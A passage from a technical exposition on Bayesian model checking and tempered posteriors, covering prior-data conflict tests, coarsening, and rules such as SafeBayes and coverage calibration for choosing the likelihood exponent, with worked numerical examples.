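The checks on the prior cannot reveal an error in a direction that the training inputs do not cover. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, its weight keeps its prior distribution and contributes nothing to the divergence. Prior standard deviations of 0.1 and 100 for that weight give the same prior predictive distribution for the training labels, and so the same p-value. But a standard deviation of 100 could make predictions very poor on images where the pixel is not black.

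Likelihood checks have a similar limitation, since they can detect misfit only where there are training data. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to y = x², checking the residuals between 0 and 1 would show the curvature. If the true relation were straight up to 1 and bent only beyond it, no check on the training data could detect the bend.

Power-scaling gives a hint here, because doubling the power of the prior reduces the standard deviation of the untested weight by 29%, while changing the power of the likelihood has no effect. This pattern indicates that the data are uninformative about the weight. A network may have many such weights, and power-scaling does not show whether their prior is good. For models with uninterpretable parameters, Kallioinen and colleagues recommend examining the sensitivity of predictions instead. If the analyst already has the deployment inputs,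 this would show which predictions at those inputs depend mainly on the prior.

### Extensions to larger models

Several recent papers extend these checks to settings where the standard versions are hard to apply. Wang, Evans and Nott consider models that can be simulated but whose likelihood is too hard to calculate. They replace the single prior with every prior whose density, up to a constant, lies between a lower and an upper curve. Under Bayes' rule, the resulting posteriors form a set of the same kind, and the ratio of the areas under its upper and lower curves measures its size. A conflict tends to make this ratio large, so they use it as the discrepancy.

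The p-value requires computing the ratio for many simulated datasets. Wang and colleagues use amortised inference, which trains neural networks once on simulated data so that each later posterior takes very little computation. For the five counts, the p-value is 0.998 when the networks are given only the sample mean, which agrees with the priors, and 0.164 when they are given only the sample variance, which does not. Wang and colleagues note that the network's posterior was unreliable in part of the second case.

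They also test whether the mean and variance contradict each other, which would indicate a wrong likelihood. The p-values are 0.003 and 0.039 with the single priors given by the two curves, but 0.793 with the whole set of priors. A wide set of priors can be compatible with so much data that it hides the problem.

*Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (Yang, Nott and Presanis, 2025) presents a check for contradictions between data sources in models that combine several, such as models of influenza severity. The check fits the model without one source and treats the result as a prior for that source. Its discrepancy measure comes from *Using Prior Expansions for Prior-Data Conflict Checking* (Nott, Seah and colleagues, 2021), which embeds the prior in a larger family and measures how fast the log probability of the data changes as the prior moves within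 that family. The analyst can choose the family to target a particular fault, such as a prior that is too narrow. In a simulation with five groups of ten observations, Yang and colleagues shifted one group's mean, and that group's p-values fell toward zero as the gap grew.

The R package *bayprior* has the simpler purpose of documenting priors for clinical trials. It approximates both the prior and the likelihood by normal distributions and reports five conflict measures, including Box's p-value and its equivalent in bits, −log₂(p). An observation of 10 in the normal example would score 39 bits. As the package's documentation notes, all five measures depend on the distance between the prior mean and the data relative to their spreads, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

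### What to do after a failed check

A small p-value shows that the data are surprising under the model, but it does not identify a better one. Nott and colleagues stress that their p-values measure surprise, not evidence, because the calculation involves no alternative. *Inference after checking multiple Bayesian models for data conflict* criticizes model checking for giving little guidance once a model has failed.

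Changing the prior until the warning disappears is a poor response because it uses the data twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it. Evans and Moshonov consider such changes hard to justify scientifically. They prefer to collect more data, or to ignore the conflict if a noninformative prior leads to practically the same conclusion. According to *Prior and likelihood sensitivity checks*, in the documentation for the software library ArviZ, an analyst can also keep the prior despite a warning if the report includes the diagnostic and the reasons for disregarding it.

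The analyst can also decide how to respond to a conflict before seeing the data. The 2021 paper by Nott and colleagues describes a proposal by Evans and Jang to set up a sequence of progressively weaker priors and move along it until the conflict disappears. Suppose the priors in the normal example have standard deviations of 1, 2, 4 and 8. For an observation of 10, the p-value is 0.015 with the third prior and 0.21 with the fourth, so the analyst stops at the fourth, with a posterior mean of 9.85 and a standard deviation of 0.99. This is sensible if the original prior was too narrow. If the instrument misread, the posterior now relies almost entirely on the wrong observation instead of compromising between it and the prior.

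The right response therefore depends on the cause of the conflict, which a p-value cannot identify. The 2021 paper gives the example of a prior based on an earlier experiment whose data turn out to have been misreported. Correcting that prior is legitimate even though the new data prompted the investigation.

*Inference after checking multiple Bayesian models for data conflict* proposes a more automatic procedure, which checks every model in a large class, discards those that conflict with the data, and bases decisions on all the remaining models together. This addresses the complaint about guidance, but only if the class contains an adequate model.

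## Tempering: raising the likelihood to a power below one

When the likelihood fails a check and no better model is available, the analyst can keep the model and give the data less weight. Tempering does this by raising the likelihood to a power w before applying Bayes' rule:

p_w(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) × p(y | θ)^w

Raising the likelihood to a power w gives a power posterior, also called a tempered or fractional posterior. It equals the ordinary posterior at w = 1 and the prior at w = 0. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) explains that a power between 0 and 1 gives the prior more influence and the data less. Every observation gets the same power, unlike in importance weighting, where the power depends on the input.

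### Effective sample size

In the normal example, with a prior of mean 0 and variance 1 and n observations of variance 1, the tempered likelihood is proportional to exp(−wΣ(yᵢ − θ)²/2). Completing the square gives

posterior mean = wnȳ/(wn + 1)

posterior variance = 1/(wn + 1)

These are the ordinary formulas with wn in place of n, so wn is the effective sample size. With w = 1/2, four observations averaging 1.5 give a posterior mean of 1 and a variance of 1/3, the same as two untempered observations averaging 1.5. For a proportion with a beta prior, k successes in n trials count as wk successes in wn trials.

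Tempering is still better than discarding data. With 100 observations and w = 1/4, the posterior is as wide as one from 25 observations, but its centre depends on the average of all 100. An average of only 25 would have twice the standard deviation across datasets.

If w stays fixed, wn keeps growing and the posterior keeps narrowing. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) summarises earlier results showing that, in large samples, a fixed power rescales the posterior variance without moving its centre. The paper then lets w shrink as data accumulate. The posterior still approaches a normal distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate if w shrinks more slowly than 1/n. For the posterior mean to be equivalent to that estimate, w must shrink more slowly than 1/√n, because otherwise the prior shifts the mean too much. Suppose 10,000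 observations average 1 and w = 0.01, which is 1/√n. The posterior mean is 100/101, so the prior has moved it by 0.0099, about as much as the sample mean's own standard deviation of 0.01.

### Fit to the data against closeness to the prior

Bayes' rule follows from probability theory if the likelihood is correct, but the rule does not by itself justify raising the likelihood to a power. One justification comes from rewriting Bayes' rule as an optimisation problem, a form that *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) credits to Csiszár, to Donsker and Varadhan, and to Zellner. Let q be any distribution over θ. The power posterior is the q that minimises

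w × E_q[−log p(y | θ)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

where E_q is the average over q. The first term measures how badly q fits the data, and the second measures how far q has moved from the prior. The ordinary posterior is the case w = 1.

The proof takes one line. Writing Z for the constant that scales the power posterior to a total probability of one, the definition of the Kullback-Leibler divergence gives

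KL(q ‖ p_w) = w × E_q[−log p(y | θ)] + KL(q ‖ prior) + log Z

The left side is never negative and equals zero only when q is the power posterior. Since log Z does not depend on q, the same q minimises the sum of the other two terms.

This argument does not require the likelihood to be true. Jewson concludes that the posterior remains valid under misspecification for anyone who accepts the two terms as the right measure of a good posterior. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, go further and allow any loss function in place of the negative log-likelihood. The power w then weights misfit against departure from the prior, and the optimisation form does not determine its value.

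With a fixed w, as with Bayes' rule, updating on half the data and then on the other half gives the same posterior as updating on all the data at once.

### Coarsening

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, derive a power below one from a different starting point. They suppose that some ideal data X₁, …, Xₙ follow the model exactly, and that the analyst sees a slightly corrupted version x₁, …, xₙ. Ordinary Bayes conditions on the ideal data being equal to the observed data, which is false. Miller and Dunson condition on the two datasets being close:

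D(observed ‖ ideal) < R

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of observed frequencies, and R is the tolerance. The analyst rarely knows R, so R gets an exponential prior with mean 1/α. A large α means the analyst expects little corruption.

1. By Bayes' rule, the new posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability that D < R given θ.
2. An exponential R exceeds a value d with probability exp(−αd), so that probability is the average of exp(−αD) over ideal datasets simulated at θ.
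3. For small differences D is approximately quadratic, so exp(−αD) behaves like a normal density with variance proportional to 1/α. The ideal frequencies scatter around the model's probabilities with variance proportional to 1/n. Averaging one over the other adds the variances, giving 1/n + 1/α.
4. The result is approximately exp(−N × D(observed ‖ model at θ)), where N = 1/(1/n + 1/α). Up to a constant, this equals the likelihood raised to the power N/n.

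The power is therefore

w = α/(α + n)

and the effective sample size is αn/(α + n), which never exceeds α. When n is much smaller than α, w is close to 1 and the result is nearly ordinary Bayes. The argument is well founded when an observation can take finitely many values. Miller and Dunson describe the extension to continuous data as heuristic.

Their main illustration is a coin that may be fair. The prior gives probability one half to a fair coin and spreads the other half evenly over all possible chances of heads. The experimenters think that recording errors could shift the proportion of heads by about ε = 0.02. Near one half, D is about 2 × (shift)², so they set 1/α = 2 × 0.02² and get α = 1,250. With 10,000 tosses, w is 1,250/11,250, or about 0.111, so the tosses count as about 1,111.

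The table applies Miller and Dunson's formulas to datasets with exactly the stated share of heads.

| Tosses | Share of heads | Probability of a fair coin, ordinary posterior | Probability of a fair coin, coarsened posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 51% | 92% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 51% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ % | 96% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 4 × 10⁻²⁸ % | 0.9% |

A share of 51% is within the tolerance, so the coarsened posterior continues to favour a fair coin however many tosses there are, while the ordinary posterior eventually rejects it. At 56%, which differs from one half by three times the tolerance, both posteriors reject the fair coin. In simulations, Miller and Dunson could not distinguish the power approximation from the exact coarsened posterior.

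Miller and Dunson also generated up to 10,000 points from a mixture of two skewed distributions and fitted a mixture of normal distributions with an unknown number of components. The ordinary posterior favoured more and more components as the data grew, because it needed them to reproduce the skew. With α = 100, the coarsened posterior continued to favour two. They chose 100 because a histogram of 100 points shows two groups but not their exact shape, so the result depends on a sensible choice of α. The simpler fit also follows the data less closely.

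If the corruption is smaller than expected, the coarsened posterior is wider than it needs to be. It also changes when the data are processed in batches, whereas a posterior with a fixed w does not. Processing the 10,000 tosses in two halves, each with α = 1,250, gives an effective sample size of 2,000 instead of 1,111, as if each half had its own independent corruption.

### Repairing the interval for a parameter

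Tempering works best when the posterior has the right centre and the wrong width, as in the earlier example of 100 observations with a standard deviation of 2 and a model that assumes 1. With a wide prior, w = 1/4 raises the coverage of the 95% interval for the mean from 67% to 95%. For any model with one parameter, the posterior and sampling variances agree in large samples when w = H/J, where H is the curvature of the average log-likelihood and J is the variance of the score.

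With several parameters, a single w can correct every width only if J is a multiple of H. The table shows the same model with a second mean, whose 100 observations do have the assumed variance of 1.

| Exponent w | Coverage for the first mean | Coverage for the second mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 95% |
| 1/2 | 83% | 99.4% |
| 1/4 | 95% | 99.99% |

*Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) reports the same problem in simulations of a misspecified model for interacting counts. Its posterior uses a weighted loss instead of a tempered likelihood, but the weight plays the same role as w. With 500 observations and a calibrated weight, nominal 95% intervals had 94.0% and 95.4% coverage for two parameters and 88.8% for the interaction between them. The interaction was also generally the most sensitive to increasing the weight.

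Tempering does not move a posterior that is centred on the wrong value. In the faulty-instrument example, the interval around 0.5 eventually excludes the true value of 0 under any fixed w, though a smaller w means this takes more readings. Coarsening can keep 0 inside the interval, but only if α is about 15 or less, which makes a million readings count as fewer than 15.

Tempering can also worsen inference when the model is correct. Alexopoulos and Demiris (2025), in *On robust Bayesian causal inference*, score a posterior by the squared error of its mean plus a penalty for intervals that are too wide or miss the true value. They prove that w = 1 gives the best expected score for a correct normal model with known variance and a flat prior. Using w = 1/4 as a precaution in this model makes the intervals twice as wide as necessary.

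### Why predictions barely change

In the example with the wrong variance, the predictive variance for a new observation is 1 + 1/(wn), where the 1 is the model's noise variance, which tempering does not change. With 100 observations, lowering w from 1 to 1/4 raises the predictive variance only from 1.01 to 1.04, while new observations vary around the sample mean with a variance of 4.04. Coverage of the 95% predictive interval therefore rises only from about 67% to 68%.

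Reaching 95% by changing w alone would take w = 0.0033, which would make 100 observations count as about a third of one observation. The posterior standard deviation of the mean would then be about 1.7, nearly nine times the correct value.

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that this is a general pattern. As n grows, the power posterior's predictive distribution and the plug-in predictive, which uses the single best estimate of θ, converge for every w in any fixed range that excludes zero and infinity. The convergence is in total variation, so the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event shrinks to zero. The theorem mainly requires that nearby parameter values give similar predictions and that the posterior concentrate around the best-fitting parameter. The result holds even if the model is wrong, in which case every w leads to the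 same wrong predictions.

Their formula for the normal example shows how soon this happens. With a correct model, a flat prior and 100 observations, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the predictive distribution is 0.0050 nats, to four decimals, at both w = 1 and w = 1/2. It is 0.0067 at w = 0.1 and becomes large only at w = 0.01, where the data count as one observation and the divergence is 0.099.

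McLatchie and colleagues found the same flattening in simulations with misspecified models. In one, they fitted a normal model to data with heavier tails. In another, half the outcomes in a regression came from a narrow distribution around 0, regardless of the inputs. In both, the choice of w mattered less as the sample grew. With heavy-tailed data, the distance to the true distribution stayed above zero at every w.

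The choice of the power w affects predictions mainly in small samples, where the posterior has not yet concentrated. If a coin has a 60% chance of success, three tosses are all failures 6.4% of the time, and the plug-in predictive then gives success zero probability. Any finite w does better. Even with 100 tosses, McLatchie and colleagues found datasets on which the choice of w affected predictions. A small w can also help when the prior is very good and data are few, because it gives more weight to the prior. The regression by Grünwald and van Ommen, where a power of about 0.4 corrected the fit, is also a small-sample case, since about 100 observations were too few for a posterior over 50 coefficients to concentrate.

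The theorem does not cover coarsening, where w = α/(α + n). The effective sample size then levels off as n grows, so the posterior never concentrates and different values of α give different predictions even with unlimited data. McLatchie and colleagues add that Bayesian neural networks do not meet the theorem's assumptions either.

Tempering also doesn't stop posterior predictive checks from detecting a misfit. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, 2026) studies a check that uses the log-likelihood as its discrepancy. For a normal linear model with known variance and a flat prior, the p-value is the same at every w. The 100 observations with a standard deviation of 2 would fail this check as badly at w = 1/4 as at w = 1.

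### Tempering the predictions as well

To correct the predictions, the analyst has to change the density of the new observation too. Wu and Martin (2021), in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, list several ways to do so. One is the twice-tempered predictive, which uses the same power in both places:

p(new y) ∝ ∫ p(new y | θ)^w × p_w(θ | y) dθ

Raising a normal density with variance 1 to the power w and rescaling it gives a normal density with variance 1/w. With w = 1/4, the noise variance becomes 4 and the predictive variance becomes the required 4.04.

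Wu and Martin prefer a simpler version that tempers only the new observation's density and not the posterior, because an error in the posterior's width affects prediction less as data accumulate, while the effect of an error in the density persists. The four options compare as follows when the true standard deviation is 2 and there are 100 observations.

| What the analyst tempers, with w = 1/4 | Coverage for the mean | Coverage for a new observation |
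|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 67% |
| Posterior only | 95% | 68% |
| New observation's density only | 67% | 95% |
| Both | 95% | 95% |

Wu and Martin tested their version with an algorithm that tunes the power w by resampling the data. With 100 observations and a model variance 0.4 times the true variance, the algorithm set w to 0.425 on average, and its upper 95% prediction limits had 95.2% coverage.

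This case is easy because the tempered density has exactly the right shape. In a harder case, Wu and Martin fitted a gamma distribution to data from a log-normal distribution, which has a heavier tail. Calibrating the upper 90%, 95% and 99% limits required average powers of 0.670, 0.506 and 0.322, so no single power corrects the whole distribution. Tuning each limit separately still improved coverage, which at the 99% level rose from 93.9% for the ordinary gamma model to 98.9%.

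### When the prior is at fault

So far we have assumed that the likelihood is the weak part of the model. If the prior is wrong instead, tempering moves the posterior in the wrong direction, because it reduces the weight on the data but not on the prior.

For the prior with mean 0 and variance 1 and a single observation of 10, setting w = 1/2 lowers the posterior mean from 5 to 3.33 and raises the standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.82. In the optimisation form, halving the weight on misfit lowers the posterior's divergence from the prior from 12.6 nats to 5.6 and raises the average misfit, leaving out constants, from 12.8 to 22.6.

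Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the prior or the observation is wrong. The table gives the distance from the posterior mean to each value, in posterior standard deviations.

| Exponent w | Posterior mean | Distance if the true value is 10 | Distance if the true value is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 1/2 | 3.33 | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| 1/4 | 2.00 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| 1/10 | 0.91 | 9.5 | 1.0 |

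Tempering helps when the likelihood is wrong but makes things worse when the prior is wrong, because it shifts the posterior's centre toward the prior and the extra width does not compensate. Tempering also means that more data are needed to resolve the conflict. With a sample mean of exactly 10, the ordinary 95% interval reaches 10 after 26 observations, while the interval with w = 1/2 needs 51.

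A power above one reduces the prior's influence, but *Uncertainty-Aware Bayes' Rule and Its Applications* (Wang, 2023) explains that this is a poor remedy because it also makes the posterior too narrow. Widening the prior avoids that problem. For the observation of 10, raising the prior variance from 1 to 100 gives a posterior mean of 9.90 and a standard deviation of 0.995. Raising the likelihood to the power 100 gives the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.0995, as though the analyst had 100 observations. If the true value is 10, the 95% interval has 95% coverage with the wide prior and about 16% with the power of 100. Wang also notes that if the prior puts all its probability on one wrong value, no power of the likelihood can change the posterior.

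The two faults can also occur together. Suppose the true mean is 10, the prior still has mean 0 and variance 1, and the 100 observations have a standard deviation of 2 where the model assumes 1. The ordinary 95% interval then covers the true mean 62% of the time. Tempering with w = 1/4, which restored 95% coverage under a wide prior, lowers it to 50% here, because the prior shifts the interval's centre by 0.38 instead of 0.10. Keeping w = 1/4 but raising the prior variance to 100 brings coverage back to 95%.

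## How the tempering exponent is chosen

In the example with the wrong variance, w = 1/4 gives the right interval, but calculating that value requires the true standard deviation, which the analyst does not know. Several rules estimate w from the data instead. They have different aims, such as a posterior that concentrates in the right place, intervals with correct coverage, or good predictions. On the same data, they can give very different exponents.

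### SafeBayes

Grünwald and van Ommen repaired their regression with a rule called SafeBayes. It needs the data in some order, the model, the prior and a grid of candidate exponents, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

1. Take one candidate w.
2. For each observation yᵢ, compute the power posterior from the observations before it.
3. Average −log p(yᵢ | θ) over that posterior.
4. Add up these losses over all n observations.
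5. Repeat for every candidate and keep the w with the smallest sum, or the largest such w if there is a tie.

Step 3 takes the logarithm of each model's likelihood before averaging over the posterior. Ordinary Bayesian model comparison averages the likelihood first and then takes the logarithm, which rewards a posterior whose members predict well only as a mixture. Suppose the posterior is split equally between two coins with chances of heads 0.2 and 0.8. The averaged prediction for heads is 0.5, with a log loss of 0.69. The SafeBayes loss is the average of the two coins' own losses, 0.92, so it does not reward mixing them. The two scores agree when the posterior is concentrated. In the regression experiments, choosing w by the ordinary score gave values close to 1 and did not improve the predictions.

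SafeBayes aims at concentration around the best-fitting parameter, not at coverage. In a normal model with known variance 1 and a very wide prior, the loss for observation i is, up to a constant,

(yᵢ − mean of earlier observations)²/2 + 1/(2w(i − 1))

The first term does not depend on w and the second falls as w rises, so SafeBayes returns w = 1 whatever the true variance is. With 100 observations, the sum is always about 7.8 higher at w = 1/4 than at w = 1. Coverage therefore stays at 67% in the example with a true standard deviation of 2.

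A variant, I-SafeBayes, evaluates the loss at the posterior mean instead of averaging it over the posterior. When the variance is known, this amounts to choosing the w with the smallest squared prediction errors.

SafeBayes requires a lot of computation because it fits a new posterior for each observation and each candidate exponent. With four candidate exponents and 100 observations, it takes 400 fits.

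### Matching information

Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, look for the w at which one observation is expected to teach as much as it would if the model were true. They measure the information in an observation x by the squared slope of the log-likelihood, averaged over the prior:

Δ(x) = ∫ p(θ) × [d log p(x | θ)/dθ]² dθ

Raising the likelihood to the power w multiplies this by w². Setting the expected information equal in the two cases gives

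w² = (average of Δ under the fitted model) / (average of Δ over the actual data)

If the model is correct, the two averages converge and w approaches 1. For a normal model with variance 1, the formula becomes

w² = (1 + A) / (S² + A)

where S² is the sample variance and A is the prior variance plus the squared distance between the sample mean and the prior mean. With S² = 4, a prior variance of 1 and a sample mean equal to the prior mean, w is 0.63. The coverage of the 95% interval is then about 79%.

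Even with A = 0 the formula gives w = 1/2, the square root of the right value, and w moves toward 1 as A grows. Holmes and Walker test the rule on observations with five times the model's variance, using a prior variance of 100. They report that its posterior is closer to the correct one than the posterior from a version that matches Kullback-Leibler divergences. But the formula gives w of about 0.98 in this case, and correct coverage needs 0.2. A prior centred far from the data also increases A, and so moves w toward 1.

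Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, match the posterior to a resampling procedure that does not assume the model is true. The procedure repeatedly assigns random weights to the observations and finds the parameter value that minimises the weighted loss. In large samples, the resulting estimates have the sandwich covariance H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n, while the power posterior with exponent w has covariance H⁻¹/(wn).

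A single number cannot make two matrices equal, so Lyddon and colleagues equate the sums of the diagonal entries of their inverses:

w = Tr(H J⁻¹ H) / Tr(H)

With one parameter, the exponent is H/J, which is 1/4 in the example. If the model also includes the second mean, whose observations do have variance 1, the exponent is the average of 1/4 and 1, or 0.625. Coverage is then about 79% for the first mean and 99% for the second.

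The analyst estimates H and J from the data, so repeated fitting isn't needed. The rule also works for loss functions that are not likelihoods, whereas Holmes and Walker's needs a likelihood as its benchmark. But the loss must be twice differentiable, and the estimate of w can be far too high in small samples.

### Calibrating intervals to their coverage

Syring and Martin, in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (2015), tune the exponent w until the credible region's coverage matches its nominal level. Measuring coverage directly would require many new datasets, so they estimate it with the bootstrap, which resamples the existing dataset.

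1. Compute the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ from the data.
2. Draw B datasets of size n from the observations, with replacement.
3. For the current w, compute the 95% credible region on each resampled dataset.
4. Record the share of these regions that contain θ̂.
5. Raise w if the share is above 95% and lower it if the share is below, by an amount proportional to the gap and a step size that shrinks over time.
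6. Repeat from step 3 until w settles.

In the example, the bootstrap reproduces the true variance of the sample mean, about 4/100, so w settles near 1/4. With 100 data points, 200 resampled datasets and 2,000 posterior draws for each, Syring and Martin's parallel program met its criterion in under five seconds on a desktop computer. The procedure takes much longer for a model that takes hours to fit.

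The result also depends on which region the analyst calibrates, an objection that Lyddon and colleagues raise.

### How the four rules compare

Wu and Martin tested all four rules in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*. In the normal example where the model's variance was wrong, only the rules of Lyddon and colleagues and of Syring and Martin kept 95% coverage as the misspecification grew.

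The regression experiments are harder. The model has four coefficients and assumes constant noise, but the real noise depends on the first input. In the most extreme version, the noise standard deviation is 1 for the highest 5% of that input's values, 0.01 for the lowest 5% and 0.1 for the rest. The table gives results over 1,000 simulated datasets, and coverage is for a joint 95% region for all four coefficients.

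| Rule | Average w, 100 observations | Coverage | Average w, 400 observations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Information matching (Holmes and Walker) | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Bootstrap matching (Lyddon and colleagues) | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |
| Coverage calibration (Syring and Martin) | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |

The squared error of the posterior mean was the same for every rule, so the choice of w affected only the width. When the noise varied less, all four rules gave exponents near 1 and coverage between 89% and 95%. Heavy-tailed noise also caused little trouble, except that the bootstrap-matching rule again set w too high.

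Syring and Martin's rule optimises coverage, so its success here is unsurprising, as Wu and Martin acknowledge. Martin is one of the rule's inventors. A comparison based on prediction error could rank the rules differently.

All four rules failed in another experiment, which used a logistic regression with the wrong curve to estimate the smallest change in a diagnostic measure that patients notice. In the worst case, coverage fell as the sample grew, and at 400 observations it was between 23% and 29% for every rule. The wrong curve shifts the best-fitting threshold, and no choice of exponent can correct that shift.

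Wu and Martin then replaced the likelihood with a loss that counts misclassified patients and defines the threshold directly. With this loss, coverage calibration gave 96% coverage in the same case, with an average w of 0.23, while SafeBayes gave 62%, with an average w of 0.97.

### Cross-validation and exponents that do not settle

Cross-validation, the usual way to tune a setting in machine learning, scores each candidate exponent w on held-out data. Ray and colleagues show that the exponents it selects can behave very strangely as the sample grows.

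In their simulations, the outcome depends on three independent standard normal inputs plus noise of variance 1, and the fitted model leaves out the first input. If that input's true coefficient is 0, the model is correct. If it is 1, the omitted input doubles the noise variance, and correct coverage requires w = 1/2 at every sample size. Ray and colleagues drew 1,000 datasets at each of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 observations (only 100 for SafeBayes at the largest size) and compared five ways of choosing w. The exponents followed three patterns:

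| Rule | Correct model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | Approaches a constant | Approaches a constant |
| Leave-one-out, squared error | Approaches a constant | Approaches a constant |
| Leave-one-out, log predictive density | Infinite in about half the datasets, otherwise shrinks like n^−0.63 | Shrinks like n^−1.04 |
| Training and test split, squared error | Infinite in about half the datasets, otherwise shrinks like n^−0.63 | Infinite in about half the datasets, otherwise shrinks like n^−0.61 |

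The fifth rule, which applies the log-density score to an approximate posterior, gave almost the same results as the exact version.

The exponent w shrinks like 1/n because a power posterior can widen predictions that are too narrow only by increasing uncertainty about the coefficients. That uncertainty depends on wn, so the score is better for an exponent that keeps wn from growing as n increases.

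The infinite exponents arise because raising w weakens the prior's pull toward zero. About half the time, the test data suggest a larger coefficient than the training data do. Any pull toward zero then makes the predictions worse, so the best score comes from removing it entirely. The posterior becomes a single point at the maximum-likelihood estimate, and the analyst reports no uncertainty about the coefficient.

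If w shrinks like 1/n, the posterior need not approach a normal distribution. For example, with a uniform prior on a coin's chance of heads and w = 10/n, the tosses count as ten however many there are. If 60% are heads, the posterior is the same beta distribution for every n, with mean 0.58 and standard deviation 0.14.

An exponent that shrinks like n^−0.63 falls below the 1/√n threshold, so the posterior mean is no longer equivalent to the maximum-likelihood estimate. In the normal example with prior mean 0, a sample mean of 1 and w equal to n^−0.63, the prior shifts the posterior mean by 0.15 at 100 observations, or 1.5 standard deviations of the sample mean, and by 0.04 at 5,000 observations, or 2.9 standard deviations. The posterior mean still improves as an estimate with more data, but more slowly than the sample mean does.

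Not all of these results held on real data. Ray and colleagues also drew subsamples from a 1988 wage survey of 28,155 men and fitted three regressions, two of which left out a relevant term. The 1/n pattern did not appear. SafeBayes gave exponents close to 1, and leave-one-out scoring of the log density always gave an infinite exponent.

### Choosing w with a posterior predictive check

Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, needed a rule for choosing the exponent w in a model that was too slow for the other rules. The model infers how the meanings of a word such as "bank" or "bug" change over time, and it treats the surrounding words as independent, which they are not. Their rule fits the model once for each candidate w and compares the log-likelihood of the real data, evaluated at the posterior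 mean, with the log-likelihoods of simulated datasets. This comparison gives a p-value, and the rule returns the smallest w for which the p-value is above 10%.

Zafar and Nicholls reason that an overfitted model matches the real data suspiciously well. Lowering w loosens the match, and their rule lowers it until just before the check would reject the model for fitting too badly. They use a threshold above the usual 5% because posterior predictive p-values tend to stay near one half. They developed the rule on texts for three Ancient Greek words and tested it on ten English datasets. The chosen exponent gave better predictions than w = 1 in every case. They offer no guarantee for other models, and say it is easy to construct examples where the rule fails.

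Le proved in June 2026 that the p-value rule for choosing the tempering exponent w can fail in normal linear models. When the noise variance is known and the prior is flat, the p-value does not depend on w. If the model's variance is too small, every candidate fails and the rule returns nothing. If it is too large, every candidate passes and the rule returns the smallest, although correct coverage would need an exponent above 1.

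When the variance is unknown and has the standard noninformative prior, the p-value depends on w but not on the data. The posterior for the variance scales with the residual sum of squares, so that sum cancels from both sides of the comparison. The number of observations, the number of coefficients and the grid therefore determine w before the analyst has seen any outcomes.

With 80 observations, three coefficients and a grid that started at 0.1, the rule always returned 0.1, whether the model was correct, the noise was heavy-tailed or the data were contaminated. The nominal 90% prediction intervals covered 97% to 99% of new outcomes and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from w = 1. With an informative prior, the choice depends somewhat on the data again, but Le attributes this to tension between prior and data, not to detection of a wrong likelihood. The proof does not apply to the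 word-meaning model. For any model close to a normal regression, Le suggests computing the p-value curve in advance, which requires no fitting.

### Learning w from held-out data

Giving w a prior and updating it along with the other parameters does not work with a power likelihood. For discrete data, every probability is at most 1, so lowering w raises the likelihood, which is always highest at w = 0.

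Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, split the data into a training part and a calibration part. The training part gives a power posterior for each value of the tempering exponent w. The probability that this posterior assigns to the calibration part is then used as the likelihood of w. This gives a posterior distribution over w, so the analyst can carry the uncertainty about w into the final answer.

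The pooled version, for estimating parameters, uses the joint probability of all the calibration data under a shared θ. With many calibration points, it favours the w whose posterior has the highest density at the best-fitting parameter. The product version, for prediction, scores each calibration point separately and multiplies the results.

In the pooled version, w depends on the error in the particular training sample. Suppose the true mean is 1, the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and 100 training observations have a standard deviation of 2 where the model assumes 1. If the training mean is 1.2, which is one standard error too high, unlimited calibration data give w = 0.25. If the training mean is 1.02, they give w = 25, because the estimate is by chance very accurate and a narrow posterior is appropriate. Coverage calibration would give about 1/4 in both cases.

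An analyst with that many calibration points could estimate the mean from them, so the method makes more sense when calibration points are scarce. Large training sets are a problem for the product version because its predictions then barely depend on w. Lee and colleagues found that the method beat standard Bayesian inference on simulated test data and chose optimal or nearly optimal values in a large text-analysis problem.

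### Tempering by goodness of fit

None of the rules that settle on a constant w stops an interval from narrowing around a wrong value. The method of Nachman and Thaler does, because it ties the exponent to a test of how well the model fits. They work with likelihood-ratio intervals, but with a wide prior and a large sample their method amounts to a power posterior with w = 1/γ, where γ is the misfit per degree of freedom:

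1. Fit the model and find the best estimate.
2. Divide the range of the data into B bins and compare the observed counts with those the fitted model predicts, using the chi-squared statistic.
3. Divide the statistic by its degrees of freedom, B − 2 for one fitted parameter, to get γ. Replace any value below 1 with 1.
4. Divide the log-likelihood ratio by γ.

If the model is correct, γ is close to 1 and little changes. Otherwise γ grows in proportion to n:

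γ ≈ 1 + nD/(B − 2)

where D is the chi-squared distance between the true and fitted bin probabilities. The exponent is therefore α/(α + n) with α = (B − 2)/D, which is the same formula as in coarsening. But coarsening needs the analyst to choose α, and here the data determine it.

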